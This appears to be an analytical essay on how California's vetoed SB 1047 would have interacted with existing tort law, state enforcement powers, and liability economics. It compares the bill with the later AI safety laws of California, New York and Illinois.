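The worry was reasonable, because an injunction would have let a judge decide what reasonable care required without an accident to examine. A jury can ask after a disaster whether a particular test would have prevented it. Without one, the Attorney General and the developer would each bring experts to argue about which tests were worth running, which might delay the release. Anthropic thought the burden manageable if the state used its powers judiciously. It also wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two or three years, which would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

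### Powers the state already had

The power to seek injunctions that the bill would have given the Attorney General looks less novel beside California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Under that law, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can ask a court to stop a company that engages in such a practice or proposes to. They can also seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, without having to show that the practice injured anyone.

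A $2,500 penalty is small for an AI developer, but violations can add up. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against a company that had misled doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately. The state would need 8,000 violations at the maximum rate to reach the $20 million that SB 1047 allowed for a first violation in the example above. A deceptive statement to a chatbot's customers could easily result in that many, but a decision to skip one safety test might count as a single violation.

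The state would have the strongest claim against a developer that lied. If a company advertised that it had tested whether its model could help with bioweapons when it had not, the Attorney General could challenge the statement as fraudulent without an AI statute. Amodei therefore went too far when he complained that nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about their protocols. A company might still argue that a technical safety policy was not the kind of statement that misleads customers.

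The Unfair Competition Law is much harder to use against a developer that is merely careless. A practice is "unlawful" under the statute if it violates some other law, and courts disagree about whether violating a common-law duty counts. In *CRST Van Expedited v. Werner Enterprises* (2007), a federal appeals court let a trucking company base an unlawful-practice claim on a rival's interference with its drivers' contracts, a common-law tort. Three years later, in *Shroyer v. New Cingular Wireless*, the same court held that a common-law violation such as a breach of contract was not enough, but neither decision binds California's state courts.

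Section 1714 of the Civil Code, which puts the duty of reasonable care in statute, would be of little help to the Attorney General before an injury, because a developer that carelessly skips a test but hurts nobody is not yet liable under it.

California courts apply different tests to the remaining term, "unfair". Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others look for a conflict with a specific public policy that the legislature has already adopted. Under the first test, the Attorney General could argue that releasing a dangerous model without testing it is unfair. Under the second, he would need a statute that sets a policy on testing AI models, and California had none in 2024, though SB 1047 would have supplied one.

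It would also have made the "unlawful" claim easy. Because the bill preserved remedies under other laws, a district attorney could have argued that a missed audit was an unlawful business practice and sought $2,500 for it, even though the bill allowed no penalty without harm or an imminent threat. A court might have rejected that argument on the ground that the legislature had deliberately chosen the Attorney General as enforcer and included the harm requirement. If the court had accepted it, more officials could have sued, and in more situations, than the bill's enforcement section suggests.

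Public nuisance law gives the state another way to act for the public. California defines a public nuisance as something that harms the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court can order the person responsible to remove it. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), ten cities and counties persuaded an appeals court that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside houses when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to pay to remove the hazard from older homes, which would protect children the paint had not yet poisoned.

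The case shows that a product can be a nuisance long after its maker has sold it. But the case took 19 years, from the first complaint in 2000 to a $305 million settlement in 2019, and lead had been poisoning children for decades before anyone sued. Judges are reluctant to stop a nuisance that has not begun unless they are confident it will happen. A developer about to publish a model's weights could argue that any harm was speculative. After publication, an order to remove the nuisance might be useless because thousands of people could already have copies.

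Attorney General Rob Bonta gave his view of these powers in January 2025, less than four months after the veto, in a *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing California Laws to Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that a business may break the Unfair Competition Law by using AI in a way whose negative effects outweigh its usefulness. He also warned that companies may be liable for supplying an AI product if they know or should know that someone will use it to break the law. He listed tort and public nuisance among the other laws that apply to AI.

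The advisory supports the view that AI developers were always subject to the law. It is weaker evidence that the state could already do what SB 1047 would have allowed. It is an enforcement official's reading of his own powers, which courts need not accept, and most of its examples concern deception, discrimination and privacy rather than catastrophic misuse. The phrase "should know" might cover a developer that ignored obvious warnings, but it does not specify which tests to run.

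Enforcement before harm is also ordinary in other parts of California law. The state requires nearly every employer to have a written programme for preventing workplace injuries, and its inspectors can fine an employer that lacks one even if no worker has been hurt. Much of SB 1047 resembles this requirement. The duty to write the programme comes from regulation, though, and is separate from an injured worker's claim.

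### Shavell on regulation and liability

The standard account of when the state should act before harm occurs is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. He asked whether liability or regulation would lead people to take the right precautions at the lower cost, and his answer depended on four factors.

A company usually understands its own activity better than an official does, which favours liability over regulation because liability lets the company choose the cheapest effective precaution. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts get involved only if harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies along with careless ones.

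The other two considerations favour regulation. The first, which worried Weil, is that a company has too little reason to prevent harm it couldn't pay for. The second is that a company has too little reason to prevent harm that victims may never sue over, perhaps because they cannot trace it to the company or because the harm appears only many years later.

Suppose a startup is worth $2 billion and has a model with a 1 in 500 chance of enabling an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. A testing programme would cost $10 million and halve the risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm. Under Hand's formula, reasonable care clearly requires the programme.

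If the startup runs the tests and a disaster happens anyway, it was not negligent and owes nothing. If it skips them and a disaster happens, it loses all $2 billion it has. A 1 in 500 chance of that is an expected loss of $4 million, so the startup comes out $6 million ahead on average by skipping a $10 million test that would have been worth $50 million to the public.

A company worth $50 billion would face an expected loss of $100 million for skipping the same tests, so it would run them. The dividing line is a company value of $5 billion, where the expected loss from a 1 in 500 chance of losing everything equals the cost of the programme. This assumes that victims would certainly win. If they had only a one in four chance, the line would rise to $20 billion. The doubts about duty and causation in California law therefore make the problem of limited assets worse.

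Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the same reasoning to frontier AI and call regulation in advance an obvious remedy. They note that most strong claims settle before judgment and that a lawsuit can take years or decades, so courts produce new rules slowly. They would probably choose regulation if they could have only one method, but they would rather have both, because a court can consider circumstances that no regulator anticipated and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

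A regulator could solve the startup's problem by requiring the tests, so that the startup had to spend the $10 million however little the company was worth. A penalty for skipping them could work even if it were far smaller than the damage from an attack, because the state is much more likely to discover a missing test than the model is to cause a disaster. Suppose the startup trained its model with $200 million of computing power and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the state will catch it and impose the full $20 million penalty. That adds $6 million to the $4 million it already expects to lose, so skipping the $10 million tests no longer saves it anything.

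The enrolled bill would not reliably have produced that result. A 1 in 500 risk might not count as an imminent threat, in which case the state could not have sought the penalty until somebody was hurt. After a $50 billion disaster, a $20 million penalty would add nothing to the startup's losses, since the victims' claims would already exceed everything it owned. The state could still have sought an injunction, but if the court would only order the startup to run the tests it should have run anyway, the startup would have some reason to wait and see whether anyone noticed. Legal fees, bad publicity and a delayed release might or might not have been enough to deter it.

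By Shavell's reasoning, the August amendments weakened the bill where liability works worst, since the July penalty for a violation alone would have deterred a startup with few assets. Anthropic objected most to this power, because it depended on the state knowing what a good protocol looked like. Choosing between these positions under Shavell's framework requires an estimate of how little the state knew and how much damage a developer could do beyond what it could pay for.

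Shavell thought it was often best to combine regulation with liability. If a regulator knows only roughly how dangerous each company is, it can set a minimum standard that suits nearly all of them and let liability push the more dangerous ones to take more care. SB 1047 was broadly similar, since it required certain precautions in advance and left tort claims in place.

Regulation can still do more harm than good in a particular case. Suppose the Attorney General asks a court to order the startup's tests, and the court takes three months to agree. If the delay costs the company and its customers $120 million, that is more than twice the $50 million of expected harm that the tests prevent. The order would be worth its cost only if the court acted faster or the model were more dangerous than estimated.

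## How the bill would have changed the risk of being sued

SB 1047 left private lawsuits to existing law, but a new statute can still affect how those lawsuits turn out. A judge may let the jury use the statute to decide what counts as careless, and plaintiffs may find useful evidence in the documents it requires.

### Borrowing the bill's standards

Suppose a city ordinance requires grocers to mop up spills within ten minutes. A clerk leaves oil on the floor for twenty, and a customer slips on it. She sues for ordinary negligence, but she may not have to persuade the jury that twenty minutes was too long. She can invoke negligence per se, as some of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI have done. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669* (1967), a court presumes negligence if:

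- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
- the violation proximately caused death or an injury to a person or property;
- the injury came from the kind of occurrence the law was designed to prevent;
- the injured person belonged to the class of people the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two points, and the judge decides the last two. According to the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a plaintiff who cannot establish the presumption may still prove negligence in the usual way.

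Nobody seems to have applied section 669 to SB 1047 during the 2024 debate. Even thezvi's guide, which discusses private lawsuits at some length, does not mention negligence per se. How the section would have worked must therefore be inferred from other cases.

The bill's lack of a private right of action would not in itself have stopped injured people from citing a violation in a negligence suit. In the California Supreme Court's *Ramirez v. Nelson* (2008), a tree trimmer died when his saw touched a power line above a couple's garden. His parents sued the couple, relying on a criminal statute against moving tools within six feet of such a line. The court refused to apply the presumption of negligence because the statute did not protect people from their own conduct. But it wrote that the statute added to the duty owed to "anyone in the world at large" whom such conduct might injure, such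 as a bystander.

The victims of an attack carried out with an AI model would resemble that bystander. SB 1047's findings describe threats to public safety, so a judge would probably have held that the bill protected the public. The bill also lacked a clause like the one in California's consumer privacy statute, which states that nobody may use the statute as the basis for a private right of action under another law.

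A plaintiff would have found it harder to show that a small disaster was the kind of occurrence the bill was designed to prevent. In the earlier example, a teenager uses a model to shut down one clinic, and a patient dies. The developer would argue that the legislature was concerned with mass casualties and losses of $500 million. The patient's family would reply that it was concerned with cyberattacks, and that this was one. Most of the families who later sued OpenAI would have had a weaker argument, because a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user is a different danger from the ones the bill listed.

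The presumption's usefulness to a plaintiff would also have depended on which duty the developer broke. Much of the bill required reasonable care, and to prove a violation of those parts, a plaintiff would have had to prove carelessness, which the presumption is supposed to make unnecessary. A missed audit or a missed 72-hour reporting deadline would have been easy to prove but would seldom have caused anyone's injury.

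The duty most useful to plaintiffs was probably the duty to implement the safety protocol as written. A private company's own safety rules do not ordinarily raise the presumption of negligence, because they are not law. In *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that a police manual did raise it against an officer who had used deadly force, because the court considered the manual a regulation of a public entity. The legislature later excluded most manuals for public employees. Under SB 1047, an AI developer that broke its own protocol would also have broken the statute, so the breach could have raised the presumption.

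A judge might still have refused to adopt the protocol as the standard of care. The Judicial Council quotes an earlier decision explaining that a statutory standard applies in a negligence suit only because the court accepts it, and that courts will not accept one that imposes liability without fault. Courts usually defer to a legislature that has based a general standard on the community's experience, but a protocol records what one company decided to promise, perhaps out of unusual caution.

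If the judge allowed the presumption, the developer could rebut it by showing that it had acted as a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have. The commentary in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se* puts the burden on the party claiming an excuse and reserves this one for special cases. A developer that had replaced an outdated test with a better one might qualify, but the plaintiffs would ask why it had not also updated its protocol, as the bill allowed.

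Plaintiffs would still have had to address causation. In *Ramirez*, the jury found the homeowners careless under the ordinary rules, but the homeowners won because their carelessness had not been a substantial factor in the death. Under one appeals court decision that the Judicial Council cites, if the plaintiff shows a violation and a "substantial probability" that it caused the injury, the defendant must prove that it did not. Another decision the Council cites leaves the burden of proving causation with the plaintiff. The first approach could have helped victims considerably, since evidence of exactly how a criminal used a model may be hard to get.

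### A statute as evidence of a duty

Negligence per se mainly concerns how careful a defendant had to be. SB 1047 might have had more influence on whether courts recognised that developers owed strangers a duty of care at all.

The California Supreme Court did something comparable with alcohol. Courts had generally held that a bar was not liable when a drunk customer injured somebody, because they treated the customer's drinking as the cause. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), a driver sued a lodge owner who had allegedly served a customer until early morning, knowing the customer would have to drive down a winding mountain road. The court let the claim proceed. It relied on a statute against serving obviously drunk people, even though that statute gave injured drivers no right to sue.

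A lawyer for the victims of an AI-assisted attack could have argued that the developer owed them a duty of care because SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care against harms that other people commit with a model's help. A court deciding whether to make an exception to that duty under the *Rowland* factors would have had the legislature's view that such harms were foreseeable and the precautions affordable.

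The developer could have replied that the legislature chose the Attorney General as enforcer and intended to leave private law alone. The clause that made the bill's duties "cumulative" with other duties partly supports that reply, though it also stopped the bill from taking away existing claims. The legislature also disliked the result of *Vesely*, the alcohol case, and abolished most of this liability in 1978. A court that knew this might have waited for a clearer instruction before extending developers' liability to strangers.

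### What a plaintiff's lawyer could have read

Without SB 1047, a victim's lawyer might know little about a developer's safety testing before suing. Some developers publish safety policies and test results, but they choose what to include. After suing, the lawyer can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, which takes time and costs money. The developer may never have written down the most useful information, or may have deleted it under a routine policy before anyone expected a lawsuit.

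The California Legislature's enrolled bill would have required a developer to publish redacted copies of its safety protocol and audit reports. The developer would also have had to keep unredacted copies, along with detailed test results, for as long as the model was available and five years afterwards. A lawyer could have read the public versions first and then used a lawsuit to demand the rest.

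The annual compliance statement, with its signed assessment of the remaining risks, could have been the most damaging document. If the officer who signed it had written that the model could help an amateur attack a utility, the developer could hardly have argued after such an attack that nobody could have foreseen it. If the developer had also ignored cheap safeguards, the statement might have supported a claim for punitive damages. Developers would have sent the statement to the Attorney General, not published it on their websites. Plaintiffs might still have obtained it through a public records request, because the bill exempted protocols and audit reports from such requests but did not list the statement. The state might have withheld it under some other exemption.

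An audit report that listed violations would not have settled a case by itself, because the developer could have challenged the auditor's view. But under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 419. Presumption of Negligence per se (Causation Only at Issue)*, a judge may tell the jury that a violation is established if the defendant admits it or the evidence is undisputed. The jury then decides only causation and any excuse. A developer that accepted an auditor's finding and promised to do better could have given the judge grounds to use this instruction.

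The August amendments generally made SB 1047 milder, but they made its disclosure rules more useful to plaintiffs. Under the earlier version, developers would have sent their full protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. Calvin explains that the legislature required public release when it removed the Division. Industry had wanted the regulator removed, but as a result private lawyers would have seen some of what the regulator would have seen.

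thezvi thought this was central to how the final bill would work. He wrote that it was counting on transparency "to help enable regular lawsuits under common law", and he hoped the prospect of those lawsuits would make developers behave responsibly. He also expected the documents to help responsible companies prove their care. That seems right for a developer whose records show a sensible decision that turned out badly. A jury that knows how a disaster ended may otherwise assume that somebody should have seen it coming.

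If a developer strengthened its protocol after an accident, California's rules of evidence would generally have prevented the victims from using the change to prove that the old version was negligent. The rules do not give the same protection to improvements made before an accident. For example, if a developer released a model in January and adopted a new test in March, and an attack in April exploited a weakness in the model that the test would have found, the victims could ask why the developer had waited to adopt it.

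### Comparison with competitors

SB 1047 told courts to compare developers' protocols only when judging care under the bill, so a judge in a private suit would not have had to give the jury that instruction. But juries may consider industry custom anyway, and the published protocols would have made the comparison much easier. An expert witness could have compared them without subpoenas to the defendant's competitors, who would probably resist handing over safety information.

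Suppose five developers publish protocols, and four of them test before release whether a model can navigate a utility's network. The fifth would have trouble arguing that the test is impractical. Anthropic told Newsom that tying liability to the quality of a developer's protocol would encourage developers to write effective ones.

The best of the five protocols would have lowered a developer's risk of losing a lawsuit but not eliminated it, because complying with a law does not prove the absence of negligence, as the Judicial Council's commentary explains. By contrast, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have given a developer civil immunity for harm its model caused if a private body had certified the model.

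Having to publish their safety protocols might also have discouraged developers from experimenting with new precautions. A developer that tries a promising new test gains some protection if the test works. But once the test is public, people harmed by a competitor's model could argue that the competitor should have used it too, and people harmed by the developer's own model could argue that the developer didn't do what it promised. Because only a few companies build the largest models, one company's unusual precaution could quickly start to look like an industry standard.

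### Waivers, indemnities and affiliated companies

SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived or burdened the enforcement of "a liability arising from a violation of this chapter", or that shifted such liability to someone else in exchange for access to a developer's products. California law already voided some such terms, so the change was smaller than it might seem to an industry used to writing its own.

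Section 1668 of the Civil Code does not let people contract out of responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *Capri v. L.A. Fitness* (2006), a man who had signed a release when he joined a gym slipped beside its pool and claimed that the gym had broken state rules on keeping pools clean. An appeals court held that the release could not protect the gym from that claim. By the same reasoning, a user's waiver might not have protected a developer that injured the user by violating SB 1047, even if the bill had not mentioned waivers.

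Californians can often waive a claim for ordinary negligence, especially in recreational activities, but they cannot waive a claim for gross negligence. A business that provides an essential service to the public usually cannot require a waiver even for ordinary negligence. The California Supreme Court set out that rule in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), after a hospital had made a patient sign a release before treating him. Whether access to an AI model counts as an essential service remains open. The answer would matter little after most of the catastrophes in SB 1047, because the victims would not have signed a waiver.

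The ban on shifting liability would have had more effect. Suppose a startup builds a tool for utilities on somebody else's model and agrees to pay if anyone sues the model's developer over the tool. California courts generally enforce such promises between businesses, even when the protected company was itself negligent, if the wording is clear enough. Under SB 1047, the developer could not have made the startup pay for damages that the Attorney General won over the developer's violation.

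The bill's effect on an indemnity for private claims is less clear. A victim's negligence suit rests on the common law, so the developer could argue that its liability did not arise "from a violation of this chapter". If the victim had used the bill to raise a presumption of negligence, the startup would have a fair argument that the liability did arise from a violation. If the startup lost that argument, paying the indemnity might bankrupt it.

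The bill also told courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable under certain conditions. Courts normally treat a company as separate from its owners. Under California's alter ego rule, they may disregard that separation if the company and its owner are not really separate and it would be unjust to let the owner escape the company's debt. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a girl drowned at a public swimming pool whose operating company had no substantial assets. The California Supreme Court considered the company's lack of money enough to support holding the people behind it liable.

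SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard the corporate boundaries between affiliates, as far as the law allowed, if the affiliates had purposely and unreasonably arranged themselves to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. A laboratory could not have safely put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with no assets while the parent kept the profits.

However, the clause protected recovery "under this section", which covered the Attorney General's lawsuits. A family suing for negligence would still have needed the alter ego rule to recover from a parent company. The state might therefore have been able to recover from a rich parent when the family could not, unless the state's own claim for damages included the family's losses.

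### One family's claim, with and without the bill

In the earlier example of the blackout that killed twelve people, the developer would owe the family $3 million if it bore a quarter of the fault. The developer had promised in its protocol to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks, but it released the model without running the test.

The table shows how the claim might go. The percentages and legal costs are invented, and each percentage applies only if the family has won the earlier stages. In the version without the bill, the developer had a voluntary protocol but kept it private.

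| | Without SB 1047 | With SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the skipped test | The family sues, demands documents and questions engineers | The family reads the protocol and audit report, then demands the test records |
| Duty to strangers | 50%: the family argues from *Weirum* and *Rowland* | 75%: it also cites the duties in the bill |
| Breach | 60%: experts argue over what a careful developer would do | 80%: the jury may presume negligence from the broken protocol |
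| Causation | 50%: the test must have been likely to lead to a safeguard that stopped the criminal | 50%: the same |
| Overall chance of winning | 15% | 30% |
| Expected award | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| Family's legal costs | $600,000 | $400,000 |

Without the bill, the family would lose $150,000 on average by suing, so the developer can ignore a letter from their lawyer unless it fears bad publicity. With the bill, the family expects to come out $500,000 ahead and would accept any settlement above that. If defending the case costs the developer $800,000, it should be willing to pay up to $1.7 million to settle. Splitting the difference gives a settlement of $1.1 million.

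The bill makes less difference if all twelve families have similar losses and share lawyers. Their combined expected award is $5.4 million without the bill, so they would sue either way. They might settle for about $5.5 million without the bill and $11 million with it. Almost all of that increase comes from the better chance of winning. Cheaper evidence matters most when a person sues alone, but SB 1047 was concerned with disasters that have many victims.

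Under the same calculation, the bill could also have lowered a developer's risk. Suppose the developer ran every test it promised and took reasonable care. Without the bill, there might be a 30 percent chance that a jury would wrongly find it careless, which makes its overall chance of losing 7.5 percent. If SB 1047 raises the chance that the court recognises a duty from 50 to 75 percent, the developer is better off only if its published records reduce the jury's chance of error to below 20 percent. Neither side could determine in 2024 whether the records would have had that effect.

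### Clearer standards or more lawsuits

Supporters expected the bill to make liability more predictable. Wiener told legislators at a hearing recorded by CalMatters that the bill "sets out clear standards for developers". Brookings noted in a commentary that developers would design the details of their own protocols, which it thought would keep compliance flexible and technically informed. A company could then have known in advance which documents a court would look at and which promises it had to keep.

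Opponents expected more uncertainty. In Hyperdimensional, Ball predicted that the state's safety guidelines would become "de facto rules" whatever their formal status. Their formal status would still have mattered in private lawsuits, because section 669 presumes negligence only when someone violates a statute, ordinance or regulation. Guidelines might have helped an expert explain what reasonable developers do, but ignoring one would have carried much less legal risk for a developer than breaking its own protocol.

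Legal uncertainty can also lead a developer to delay a useful model or withhold its weights to avoid being sued. OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California to avoid the bill's requirements (Fortune, 2024). Wiener called this a "tired argument", since the bill would also apply to companies elsewhere that served Californians. Moving would not have offered much protection from private suits either, because a Californian injured in California by a product sold there can usually sue the seller in the state's courts.

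thezvi had little sympathy for companies that feared greater exposure. If tort law already made their plans unlawful, he argued, they could object to the bill only because it would be harder to get away with carelessness. This is a good answer to the developer that skipped the test. It does not help the careful developer, which may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, or lose to a jury that misunderstands the evidence.

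The bill would probably have increased careless developers' risk of being sued by more than it changed the risk for careful ones. Plaintiffs could have compared what a developer did with what it had promised in writing. This would have helped them less in the hardest cases, where the developer had kept all its promises and the parties disagreed about whether it should have promised more.

### Who would pay

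A better chance of winning does little for victims if the developer cannot pay. SB 1047 did not include the insurance requirement Weil had proposed, and even he thought the losses from a catastrophe could exceed what any plausible policy would cover. California also does not allow insurance to pay punitive damages, so developers would have had to pay those themselves.

The documents the bill required could have made ordinary coverage easier to sell. Insurers have to estimate how likely a customer is to cause a loss, and audit reports would have let them compare developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough records of good governance could reduce liability and improve access to insurance. That research is only suggestive for AI, because nuclear operators work under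 a different system. Federal law has capped their liability for accidents since 1957, with the cap tied to the insurance the industry can obtain, while SB 1047 offered developers no cap.

Some insurers have since looked for ways to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions may not be widely used, and a large developer may buy specialised coverage instead. But a startup whose policy contains a broad exclusion would have to pay its own lawyers and any judgment. If it ran out of money, the blackout families could win their case but collect very little.

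## What later AI laws did with the duty and with liability

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can observe how it would have changed lawsuits or developers' conduct. But legislators in California, New York and Illinois later passed laws covering much the same companies. Which parts of SB 1047 they reused and which they left out is some evidence of what lawmakers and companies considered new or costly.

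The table compares those laws with the enrolled SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act appears twice because the legislature passed one version in June 2025 and then rewrote it under an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No, but safeguards against unreasonable risk | No | No |
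| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of training compute cost | $1 million each | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
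| Outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Right for injured people to sue under the law | No | No | No | No | No |

### California's second attempt

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

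SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to be adequate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the final week of the session, explains that developers need only disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care.

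The startup in the earlier example could save money by skipping a $10 million safety test worth $50 million to the public. SB 53 does little to change that incentive. If the startup has less than $500 million in revenue, it doesn't need a framework. A larger company could leave the test out of its framework. If it promised the test and then skipped it, a 30 percent chance of a $1 million penalty would add only $300,000 to its expected costs.

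SB 53 is stricter than the enrolled SB 1047 in one way, because the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework even if nobody has been hurt or put in imminent danger. Anthropic proposed something close to this in July 2024, when it accepted state enforcement against developers that failed to publish or follow a safety plan. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which suggests that the company's main objection in 2024 was to letting the state judge the quality of a plan before any harm, rather than to all enforcement before harm.

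The committee lists the concessions made to SB 53's opponents between July and September 2025. Legislators dropped an audit requirement that would not have started until 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The July version already lacked a duty of reasonable care. Wiener had left it out before those negotiations, so SB 53 is weak evidence that companies bargained the duty away.

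One change to the definitions narrowed SB 53's coverage of misuse. According to the committee's July analysis, the bill then covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September text still covers expert-level help with making biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The attack on the utility in the blackout example would fall outside the law because the criminal directed it himself. It would also be too small. It caused twelve deaths and less than $1 billion in losses, and SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

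SB 53 leaves existing tort claims in place and may make some of them easier to win. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, so a victim could argue that violating the plan raises a presumption of negligence, as the victim could have argued under SB 1047. No court appears to have ruled on that argument, and a judge might reject it for harms smaller than the catastrophes SB 53 addresses. Still, any developer that opposed SB 1047 because of its indirect effect on private lawsuits faces the same risk under SB 53, even though SB 53 has no duty of care.

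### New York's abandoned ban

New York offers better evidence that the substantive duties were burdensome, because legislators there voted for some of them and then removed them. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, required large developers to adopt appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm and prohibited them from releasing a model if the release would create such a risk.

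New York's legislature had addressed the objection about liability for other people's crimes more carefully than California did in SB 1047. If a person used a model to cause harm, the harm would count as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions closely resemble the common law on causation and superseding causes. A developer that objected to SB 1047 only because "materially enabled" was too vague should have found New York's wording much easier to accept.

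Hochul nevertheless signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The amended version follows SB 53 closely, has no ban on release, and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and parts of the European Union's AI Act as laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose risks.

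Companies did not get everything they might have wanted, since New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline instead of adopting California's 15 days. Hochul presented the changes as giving the two states a common standard. She could plausibly have removed the ban for that reason even if she thought developers could tolerate it, because a company that releases one model nationwide benefits from one set of rules.

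### Illinois and the return of audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, after it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of the law follows the California and New York model, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard. But Illinois added the yearly outside audit that California had dropped from SB 53 less than a year earlier.

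The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than the one in SB 1047. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosures, including the requirement to follow its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. In 2024, Anthropic worried that California might use its rules for auditors to shape what reasonable care meant. That is less of a concern in Illinois because the act has no duty of care.

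SB 1047 would have allowed no penalty against the careful developer in the earlier example, whose auditor withdrew late in the year, because the missed audit neither hurt nor endangered anyone. Illinois could seek up to $1 million for the same lapse, but a court might impose much less, since the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

Developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which could help injured people's lawyers as SB 1047's audit reports might have. The law also preserves people's existing rights and remedies, but it exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a lawyer would probably have to sue before seeing them.

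The House vote would probably not have been unanimous if lawmakers had regarded every audit as an extraordinary burden. The vote is weaker evidence of what companies thought. They may have accepted the audits because they preferred them to a duty of care or because they expected Illinois to pass something anyway.

### Two California laws on lawsuits

AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law is now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, according to *New Laws 2026*, near the general negligence rule in section 1714.

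The debate over AB 316 resembled the one over SB 1047. The trade group TechNet argued that barring developers from claiming the AI caused the harm autonomously would risk making them strictly liable and would cut off arguments about foreseeability and careful design. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and would codify something "obvious". The committee found no sign that anyone had used the defense in California and doubted that it would succeed.

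Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that did not exist, and the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The final text of AB 316 addresses much of TechNet's objection. Defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law therefore removes one defense but doesn't decide whether a developer owes anyone a duty. The developer in the blackout example could still argue that it owed no duty to strangers and that the criminal caused the harm.

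AB 316 supports Wiener's general claim, because the legislature assumed that people could already sue AI developers under ordinary law. It also supports the view that clarifying the law can matter, because the committee thought developers might someday use a model's unpredictability to complicate causation. The legislature used the bill to settle that argument in advance.

The March 2025 version of SB 813, by contrast, would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified its model. This defence would not have applied to claims of intentional misconduct. The bill resembled the bargain that Ball favoured, in which companies accept outside standards in return for protection from lawsuits.

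The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that SB 813 would let a certified developer escape liability even if it had been negligent. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in the certified software of its self-driving cars, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. By contrast, the committee said, negligence law already gives companies a reason to test their products and monitor the risks. It called SB 1047 a floor for AI governance and SB 813 a ceiling.

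In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would have presumed that a certified developer had been careful until the plaintiff produced evidence to the contrary. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official summaries of successive versions, shows that legislators dropped the presumption when they rebuilt the bill around a state commission. They later removed the commission too.

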